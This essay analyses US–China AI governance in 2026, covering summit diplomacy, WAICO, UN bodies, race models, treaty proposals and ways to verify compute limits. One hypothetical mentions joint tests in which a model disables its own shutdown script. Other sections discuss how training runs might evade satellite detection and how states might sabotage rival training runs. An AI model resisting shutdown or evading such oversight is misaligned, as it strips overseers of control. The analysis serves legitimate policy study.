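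He presented all this as part of a competition, saying that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. Six days later the Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for chip exports to several countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent's department had helped draft the latest restrictions. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the Americans wanted to cooperate only on the risks that worried them.

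Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three people who were there gave differing accounts of what was said about AI.

According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. The only new agreement explicitly attributed to both sides is to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole. The Straits Times describes the Chinese account as containing a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, but Xinhua's English version attributes the sentence on AI only to Xi.

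Bessent described a more specific agreement to the television channel CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. It would also be a change of position, because both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026. But Xinhua doesn't mention it, and the word "involved" is loose enough to cover an officer who approves a list of targets in ten seconds. Even a strict version would restrict only how armies use AI, so labs could still build whatever they wanted.

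At a press conference in Washington on November 20, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "some joint guardrails", after remarking that super intelligence (SI) might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, reports that nobody announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

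The leaders probably did not agree on a limit to AI development, since no two of these accounts describe the same limit. More likely, they had a short, friendly conversation about keeping AI under control, and each side announced the parts it wanted to. It is also unclear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place, or whether the two governments counted the meeting in Shenzhen as that session.

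Trump's remark still matters, because he had long argued that regulation would help China win. Only a day earlier he had said that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may see no contradiction, since guardrails that he and Xi set would give no one else power. He also had domestic reasons to sound more careful. A growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they disliked unlimited data-centre construction.

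Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent's speech and the chip restrictions fit that description well. Such an arrangement could still make both countries safer, but China would have to accept being second, and Xi gave no hint in Shenzhen that it would.

The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. The talks that began in Geneva ended with Biden's presidency, and the current dialogue could end just as easily because it is based on an unsigned list and a personal friendship.

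### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi launched it in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal, Pakistan and Russia. Chatham House classes all 29 as Global South countries, though the term usually excludes Russia. The United States and its main Western allies did not join. A Chinese official privately told Chatham House's analyst that Beijing planned to expand the membership greatly, mostly by adding developing countries.

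Members get training and help with adopting AI, and China gets partners in writing international rules for its use, as well as customers. Alibaba's Qwen models have nearly a billion downloads, and a country whose officials learned AI on Chinese models will probably find Chinese standards convenient. Xi promised that the organisation would help prevent "new historical injustice in AI", which appeals to governments that had little say in earlier technology rules. China may restrict exports of model weights, which would weaken that appeal.

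WAICO is poorly placed to restrain an AI race. The frontrunner isn't a member, and none of the countries named above has a company near the frontier. WAICO's rules could bind China, but China leads the organisation and would be unlikely to let it stop a Chinese project. Chatham House describes WAICO as a body for setting norms and building skills, and mentions no power to inspect laboratories or halt training runs.

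It could matter more for computing power. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are founding members, and the chip licences that Washington announced in November covered all three. If members agreed to report large data centres, outsiders could see more clearly where Chinese companies train their models, though Beijing has no obvious reason to want that.

According to Chatham House, China's stated vision for AI rejects a form of AGI in which models train themselves and become a superintelligence beyond human control. A rule against letting AI systems train their successors without people in charge would restrict the most dangerous part of a race. So far China has stated this only as a principle and hasn't proposed enforcing it at home or abroad.

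### The United Nations

In 2024 China and the United States co-sponsored each other's non-binding resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries develop their own AI.

The UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientific experts that summarises the evidence on AI every year but isn't allowed to tell governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military AI, so they can't discuss military projects, which a government in a race would be most likely to hide.

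By then the United States had turned against UN involvement. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Developing countries have a majority there, and many of them are friendly to China or buy its technology. The United States leads in chips and models and would have to share that advantage in a larger forum, so it prefers to deal with China directly. Each government favours the venue where it is stronger, so its preference is weak evidence of how much it cares about safety.

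The panel might still influence a race indirectly. In the mathematical models of AI races, a state's choice depends largely on how likely and how harmful it thinks a catastrophe would be. If Chinese and American leaders read the same summary of the evidence, their estimates might converge. But they would have to trust the summary, and the American vote suggests that American leaders might not.

### Rules with legal force

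The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a limit than anything the United States and China have agreed. This law binds 27 countries and also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, its developer must assess and reduce serious risks or risk a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs for released Chinese models are about double that size, so the law could apply to China's leading developers as well as America's.

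The EU AI Act exempts military and national-security uses, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe. A government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would give up European customers to build it. The Act may make ordinary commercial models safer, but it would have little effect on a secret national project.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The United States signed it under Biden, but China has not. Parties to the treaty don't have to apply it to their national-security activities.

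### The meeting in Miami

Trump will host the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, at his family's golf resort near Miami on December 14 and 15. On December 5, Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported that Trump had said Xi would attend. The summit would be their fourth meeting of the year and their first obvious chance to say what the joint guardrails are.

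The G20 as a whole is unlikely to agree on limits, because the United States sets the agenda as host and has asked the group not to govern AI. New technologies are among the G20's main topics, alongside deregulation and energy security, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the programme.

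A deal between the two leaders is more plausible, though they will have much else to discuss. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and China has threatened to retaliate against the new chip restrictions. Beijing might offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for easier access to chips. Washington would find that hard to accept, because more chips would help Chinese labs catch up.

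## How could a stronger agreement change the incentives?

A stronger agreement could make cutting corners less tempting by raising the value of second place, lowering the cost of safety work, limiting what a state that rushes could build, or punishing violations. In theory, fairly modest terms could keep two evenly matched states from racing. But the United States and China aren't evenly matched, and the most ambitious proposals would require the United States to give up much of its lead. No government is known to have adopted any of them.

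### How much the terms could matter

Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race gives a rough idea of the effect. If the winner takes everything, two evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause (both developing superintelligence with full care) only if they consider a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Suppose an agreement guaranteed the loser 30 percent of the value of winning. The winner's advantage would fall from 1 to 0.7, and the threshold would become:

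(0.7 ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.8

Here 0.15 is the risk of catastrophe that a racing state accepts, 1.5 reflects how much speed it gains, and 0.5 is each state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Leaders who put the harm from catastrophe at 1 would race without the guarantee but could keep to a pause with it. If they put the harm at 2, the guarantee would reduce how sure each state must be of the other's restraint before it holds back, from 79 percent to 42 percent.

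Other terms could lower the threshold by about as much:

| Terms | Cost of catastrophe above which a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|
| No agreement, winner takes everything | 1.6 |
| The loser gets 30 percent of the value of winning | 0.8 |
| Careful development costs half as much speed | 0.8 |
| A state that races alone loses a tenth of the value of winning | 0.8 |

The last two rows apply the formula to cases that Roussel and colleagues don't discuss, and the last row adds a penalty that isn't in their model. With all three terms, the threshold would fall below zero, so even leaders who thought a catastrophe was no worse than ending up with nothing would hold back. These numbers are rough, but they suggest that negotiators could make up for a weak term by strengthening another.

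### Sharing the prize

The winner could promise to sell its AI's services to every country at the same price, publish its medical discoveries, or pay part of the profits into a common fund. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, combines sharing AI's benefits with measures against global risks.

But a country that controlled a superintelligence might no longer need to keep its promises. If Beijing saw only a 50 percent chance that Washington would pay, a promise of 30 percent would be worth 15 percent, and the threshold would fall only to 1.2 instead of 0.8. RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. By that logic, a yearly supply of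 computing power would persuade China more than a share of profits that might arrive in 2040.

Some of the prize is also hard to share, because power is relative. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about a proposal described below, gives the example of the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If they started level, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. People in both countries would be vastly richer, but China's leaders might still fear for their survival. To address this, the proposal would confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This would be much more intrusive than a common fund.

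The model assumes that the winner loses nothing by sharing. This is nearly true of a cancer drug, which works just as well in Shanghai if patients in Boston also take it, but a country can't share military dominance without losing it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known agreement in which countries accepted limits on a technology in exchange for access to it. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to nuclear power and other peaceful uses, and countries with the technology promised to help. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards giving up their own weapons, and not to help other countries get them.

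The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed the incentives for countries such as Sweden, which had seriously considered building a bomb. Under the treaty, Sweden could have nuclear power without a weapons programme, and it had less reason to fear that its neighbours would build bombs. Breaking the treaty would have put its nuclear trade at risk. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan another reason not to build them.

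Access also gave some countries the means to cheat. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by tightening their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. North Korea joined the treaty, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Access to AI could create a similar problem, because a country with generous access to a strong model can use its answers to train its own.

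A bargain modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would suit countries that are unlikely to build the most powerful AI themselves. Brazil, for example, might agree not to host unlicensed training runs in exchange for cheap access to the best models. But the treaty is a poor guide to a deal between the United States and China, because it let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons. If Washington and Beijing kept racing while asking everyone else to hold back, they would remove only the least dangerous competitors. China itself long dismissed the treaty as discriminatory and didn't join until 1992.

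### Changing beliefs and making safety cheaper

Joint tests could change how dangerous leaders think AI is. Suppose Washington rated the harm from a catastrophe at 5 and Beijing rated it at 1. Beijing's estimate would be below the threshold of 1.6, so it would race even if it expected American restraint. If Chinese and American scientists tested the same model and watched it disable its own shutdown script, Beijing might raise its estimate to 2, which would be enough for a mutual pause to hold. Chinese officials would probably believe their own scientists more readily than an American company. Joint tests could also show that the danger was smaller than people feared, which would make a pause harder to sustain but less necessary.

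Shared research could speed up safety work. Rendall and colleagues think such cooperation might succeed even if every attempt to limit AI failed, because no state gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence. They point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They suggest starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

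Shared safety research could also make racing more attractive if it mainly helped developers who rush. Suppose it cut the risk of hasty development from 15 percent to 5 percent without changing how much speed a state gained by racing. The threshold for a mutual pause would rise to about 6.8, because rushing would be more attractive. The world might still be safer, since a race would be a third as dangerous. Research that shortened careful testing would lower the threshold, so joint projects should probably start there.

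William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, wants governments to wait for better evidence and then negotiate quickly. In January 2026 he proposed a convention that would begin when AI started to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would use benchmarks and economic data to decide when that point had come. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier development for one month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, investment in safety, new weapons and the resources of space.

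By then the danger would be easier to see, but other countries could still influence whichever one was ahead. The United States would still make most of the decisions, much as it dominated the drafting of the UN Charter. In return, it would face a lower risk of theft, interrupted supplies and attack. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress.

A month is very little time to negotiate an agreement, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took years. MacAskill expects governments to do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions. China seems to have little incentive to attend if its delegates could only offer advice. MacAskill considered giving other countries more power but judged that this would be much harder to get through American politics.

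### Limits on what anyone may build

Some researchers would restrict AI development directly, so that a state would have little to gain from skipping safety tests. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. These restrictions would last until development could proceed without the risks of extinction, war and misuse that the drafters fear.

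Leaders would have to take the danger very seriously to accept this, because they would give up the benefits of stronger AI for an unknown number of years. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent, they would have to consider a catastrophe at least 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would slow AI down and let countries keep using and improving it. Its leaders think people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and also called Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as a recommendation and makes no claim that it will happen. As *Introducing Plan A* describes it, the agreement would work like this:

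1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, with auditors in the factories.
2. They trace existing chips, partly through the manufacturers' customer records, and move them to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect.
3. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train and sell models below the ceiling.
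4. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. They then spend about ten years using these systems to solve alignment and many other problems.

The ceiling is meant to make racing pointless, because a lab that skipped its tests still could not release anything stronger than a careful competitor could. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and the plan envisions economic growth far faster than any in history.

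The plan is less clear about who decides when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for this and so is only half a deal. If American companies were ready for a higher ceiling and Chinese companies weren't, each government would have a commercial reason to disagree about safety. The plan's main answer, described in *Total research transparency would be nice*, is to let each side see all of the other's AI research. That would make it harder to invent a safety concern, but the two governments could still read the same research and disagree. It would also give Chinese labs many of the ideas behind the American lead.

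### An agency or a joint laboratory

An international agency could make some of these decisions instead of the two governments. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the comparison is badly flawed. Governments accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examined a leading AI model might learn about a country's weapons, intelligence work and best companies. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too many other secrets.

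Governments could instead build the most powerful AI together. With most of the world's best researchers and chips in one joint laboratory, no country would have to worry about finishing second. MacAskill explored this in Forethought papers on an international AGI project.

A similar idea failed for nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. An international AI laboratory would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. American companies would have to hand over their best methods at the start, and a country that later left could use what its researchers had learned to resume the race from a more advanced position. The laboratory's directors might also gain more power than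 governments could easily check.

### Making cheating expensive

A penalty worth a tenth of the value of winning would halve the threshold in the table, but only if the cheating state was certain to face it. If other countries had a 50 percent chance of catching the cheating state, the penalty would have to be twice as large. They would also have to act before that state finished its system, because trade sanctions would not deter a state that already had superintelligence.

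The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined penalties with payments. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 they agreed to create a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes, and China joined the protocol the next year. China has therefore accepted costly limits on an industry when the terms included financial help and enough time to adjust. The precedent is limited, though, because these chemicals didn't affect the balance of power, as advanced AI could.

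Losing access to chips would be the most natural penalty for China, whose AI companies rely heavily on American hardware. The United States could sell China more chips, or let Chinese companies rent more abroad, for as long as those companies met agreed safety standards. The threat of losing access will weaken as Chinese factories get better at making chips, which is a reason to negotiate sooner. China has leverage too, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

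Vaynman and Volpe propose enforcement by an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree on standards for military AI, such as hidden identifying marks, separate hardware or decisions that inspectors can trace. Companies and countries that rejected the standards would lose access to advanced military technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments can make military technology visibly different from civilian technology. For example, in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground.

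Companies might join an agreement for commercial reasons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, American chemical firms could have lost up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of markets regulated under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments are large customers for AI, so they could put similar pressure on AI companies.

The cartel wouldn't slow anyone's progress towards AGI, but it might calm a race by making governments less afraid of secret AI weapons. Vaynman and Volpe concede that it would work only if nobody could keep a secret lead for long and being first didn't bring an overwhelming advantage. A government that already believed this would have little reason to race, even without the cartel.

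### Who has to sign

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out other countries that AI developers depend on. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Netherlands supplies the machines that print their circuits, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory they need. Malaysia and Singapore host data centres that Chinese companies use. A lab that disliked the limits could move to a country outside the agreement, which might welcome the investment if it had enough chips.

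Other countries also have AI developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, though most would be far from the frontier today. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players. Vaynman and Volpe think a two-country deal would be insufficient, both for this reason and because companies shape AI as much as governments do.

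The United States and China may still have to agree first. Other governments could not expect their own restraint to matter much while American and Chinese labs were racing. Two countries can also negotiate more easily than 30, especially when China prefers to work through the United Nations and the United States doesn't. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with an agreement between two rivals. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the disputed article on inspections blank, and other countries then won changes.

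Under Plan A, the other countries would become observers with little say. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, use of the AI systems and a share of the wealth. *Introducing Plan A* treats these benefits as nice but not strictly necessary, on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI. That underestimates how much cooperation the plan needs. Officials in Taiwan or the Netherlands could delay inspections or demand security guarantees, and Beijing and Washington are unlikely to agree on what to promise Taiwan.

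### Would a lead be safer than a treaty?

Leopold Aschenbrenner would rather rely on an American lead, and the United States could use part of that lead to work on safety. As Rendall and colleagues describe his plan, the United States would then oversee the creation of an international safety system from a position of power. The advantage is that the United States could start without trusting China or waiting for it to sign an agreement.

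Whether a US lead would be enough depends largely on how long it takes to make a superintelligence safe. If it takes three more months, a lead of six to nine months is enough. If it takes the ten years that the AI Futures Project allows, no plausible lead would be long enough, and the United States would need other countries to wait as well. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so relying on a lead alone is risky.

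Aschenbrenner also fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues agree that this is a risk but point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States too. Beijing has its own reasons to distrust the plan, under which it would have to accept whatever rules Washington chose.

However, a lead and an agreement can support each other. A country that is ahead has something to trade, and it can risk a short pause even if it suspects its rival of cheating. MacAskill's one-month convention relies on this, since it would use up only a small part of an American lead of six to nine months.

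### Could threats of sabotage do the job?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can deter a bid for dominance without a treaty. If one country seemed about to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

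This threat could restrain a frontrunner more easily than a laggard. Mueller suggests in a footnote that a state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker AI industry if it could cripple its opponent's stronger one. China could therefore threaten American projects more credibly than the United States could threaten Chinese ones. The arrangement would do less to stop a laggard from cutting corners in an ordinary commercial project, since nobody would see the project as a bid for dominance.

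Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a determined project. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research, though they think it more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. Mueller adds that small acts of sabotage are hard to deter by threatening retaliation because attackers could disguise them. A company might also blame a rival for a failed training run that had an ordinary technical cause.

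Under deterrence, a government that feared sabotage would also hide and harden its data centres, which would make its intentions harder to read. Mueller mentions that a government could deliberately leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival, but this would be technically difficult and would expose them to other attackers too. The two sides would also have to negotiate much of a treaty, because they would need to agree on what counted as a bid for dominance so that neither made one by accident.

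The threat of sabotage could still back up an agreement by making violations more dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a less confrontational alternative, in which the United States makes its AI industry harder to cripple and prepares defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If American leaders were confident the country could survive coming second, they would have less reason to cut corners to be first. These measures would reduce the winner's advantage without an agreement, though Beijing might see some of the defences as preparation for an attack.

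### Would China gain from a pause?

If both countries slowed down equally, the gap between them would stay about the same. Critics say a pause would help the trailing country catch up, which is true if only the leader stops. It could also be true of a joint pause if the trailing country used the time to steal model weights. MacAskill concedes that the convention he proposes would give other countries an extra month to steal them, but he expects most of those countries to value a seat at the negotiations more.

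A common ceiling on AI capabilities would erase the American lead, because Chinese labs would reach it within months while American labs were held there. The AI Futures Project expects Beijing to accept a ceiling partly because the country that is behind should welcome a rule that makes the two sides equal.

The United States would give up a lot by accepting the tie. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 wins about 95 percent of the time if both states take full care, but only half the time at parity. If the winner takes everything, accepting the tie means losing about 45 percent of the value of winning. If second place were worth 80 percent as much as first, the frontrunner would lose only about 9 percent, so sharing benefits could matter as much for Washington's agreement as for Beijing's.

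Under the model's assumptions, the United States shouldn't accept the tie, because it could remove the danger from any system it built by taking full care on its own. The case for a common ceiling depends on two factors the model leaves out. Even careful developers may need years of research before they can control a superintelligence, and a reckless Chinese project could do serious damage without winning.

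Many Americans also expect that China would sign an agreement and then break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. MIRI's draft and Plan A both assume that neither side will trust the other, so they rely on checks. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections can make cheating harder even when they don't prevent it, and that Iran struggled to hide its nuclear activities because it had already accepted safeguards.

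Beijing has good reasons for the same suspicion. In 2018 the United States left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, less than three years after it took effect. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the private companies that own American laboratories and data centres could challenge restrictions in court, and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A president could quickly sign an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could cancel it just as quickly. An agreement that depended on a decade of American restraint would have to survive at least two presidential elections.

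An agreement could be written to reduce the damage if either side left it. The two governments could start with a limit that requires little sacrifice, such as a shared rule against letting AI systems train their successors unsupervised, and add stricter ones once both had complied. They could also deliver chips or data-centre access in yearly instalments, so that a country that broke the rules would lose the next instalment and the other side would have given away little.

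### When training gets cheaper

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable AI with less computing power, so a fixed cap gets weaker every year. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary university clusters as well as a few enormous data centres.

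Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improved, but that would restrict more and more harmless work. Scher and colleagues would limit large training runs and also restrict dangerous research, which should slow the improvement in algorithms. But a government can count chips more easily than it can tell whether a mathematician's new idea is dangerous, and many scientists would resist having to ask permission.

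Consumer electronics could eventually become a problem too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses whether someone could gather 5 to 10 percent of all 2026 consumer hardware without being noticed. Plan A's designers consider that a risk if production roughly doubles. They suggest limiting the total and letting companies trade shares of it, or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

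The AI Futures Project accepts that these measures would only delay the problem. *Introducing Plan A* gives three reasons to finish the work within a decade or two: training gets cheaper, the agreement would probably break down eventually, and any chips one side had hidden would be a danger. A temporary cap is worth having if researchers use the time to learn how to control more powerful systems. If they don't, the race could resume with many more countries able to join it.

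## Could compliance be checked?

Governments can already find very large AI data centres from space, and after a few years of serious work they could probably check how much computing power a rival uses for training. They would find it much harder to check the quality of the rival's safety work, which matters more for telling whether it is cutting corners. The most revealing checks also require access to data centres, which neither the US nor China has publicly offered the other.

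### Why each side needs to see the other's restraint

In the trust dilemma modelled by Roussel and colleagues, each of two evenly matched states must be 79 percent sure the other will hold back before it does the same, if both consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good. Suppose Beijing starts out 50 percent sure that Washington is keeping an agreement, and would detect cheating 80 percent of the time. If it finds none, it should become about 83 percent sure (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83), which is enough for it to hold back. If it could detect cheating only half the time, finding none would leave it 67 percent sure, and it would race. Beijing needs a detection rate of about 73 percent to reach the 79 percent threshold.

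The Oxford University report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a way to check compliance, two states may be unable to make a deal that both would like. In a prisoner's dilemma, checks help only if they lead to penalties and catch the cheating before the cheating state finishes its AI system.

### Satellites and electricity

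Satellite photography is the least intrusive check, because it doesn't need the consent of the country being photographed and reveals little except the size and location of its buildings. AI data centres can usually be identified by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures data centres in H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are conspicuous on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

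Electricity records could narrow the search, though the country under suspicion would have to hand them over. A steady load of 10 megawatts might also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

Neither method shows what the computers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to other checks. Intelligence agencies may see more than the public studies suggest, since the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study.

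### Chip records

Governments could also track chips from the factory, because few companies make the most advanced ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips worldwide may be impossible to trace. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has matched only about 15 percent of the total to specific buildings.

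Tracking new chips could begin fairly soon if manufacturers cooperated, and it would mainly expose their sales and customer lists. It would work less well for chips made in China, because foreign governments can't see the manufacturers' records unless Beijing opens them. A register would also miss chips smuggled before it began.

### How large a training run would show up?

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs behind released Chinese models each took about 2×10²⁵ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice, or about 3.5×10¹⁹ a day. A run that size would therefore take about 580,000 chip-days, or 6,400 chips working for 90 days. Those chips would draw a little over 6 megawatts, so satellites could miss them, and they would make up only about 0.6 percent of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributes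 to China.

The same arithmetic gives very different answers for the limits that people have proposed:

| Training run | Calculations | H100s for 90 days | Power | Visible from space if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest cap, in MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |
| Largest released Chinese models | 2×10²⁵ | 6,400 | 6 MW | Possibly not |
| Threshold in China's draft export rules | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes |
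| A run 25 times as large as the Chinese ones | 5×10²⁶ | 160,000 | 160 MW | Yes |
| Loosest cap among published proposals | 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |

These figures are rough. Less efficient chips would draw more power, and a developer with more time could use fewer chips. A thousand H100s could finish the Chinese run in about 19 months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult for a government to hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips, but they could not rule it out.

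More efficient training would soon undermine a check that relies on size. If training needs two-thirds less computing power each year, the run that takes 160,000 chips now would draw less than 10 megawatts in about two and a half years and need only about 6,000 chips in three. Satellites could help enforce a high cap at first, but inspectors would have to be inside the data centres before the end of the decade.

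### Declarations and inspectors

Under most proposals, each country would declare its large data centres and let inspectors visit them. Inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the manufacturers' records, and install sealed cameras so that nobody could move the chips unnoticed. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires continuous on-site checks of how the chips are used.

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

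1. Did the declared work really take place as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs in secret?
4. Does the country have any large data centres that it hasn't declared?

A cheater only has to get past the weakest of these checks. Counting chips helps with the fourth question, but an inspector looking at a rack of them can't tell whether they are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

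Visits to data centres could start without new technology. They would expose each site's layout and capacity, which a military planner might find useful. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than what runs on the chips, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that a later inspection would reveal less.

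### Devices in or beside the chips

Vaynman and Volpe argue, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that any AI inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too many other secrets. Engineers are trying to avoid this problem with devices that check what a data centre does and reveal only whether it broke a rule.

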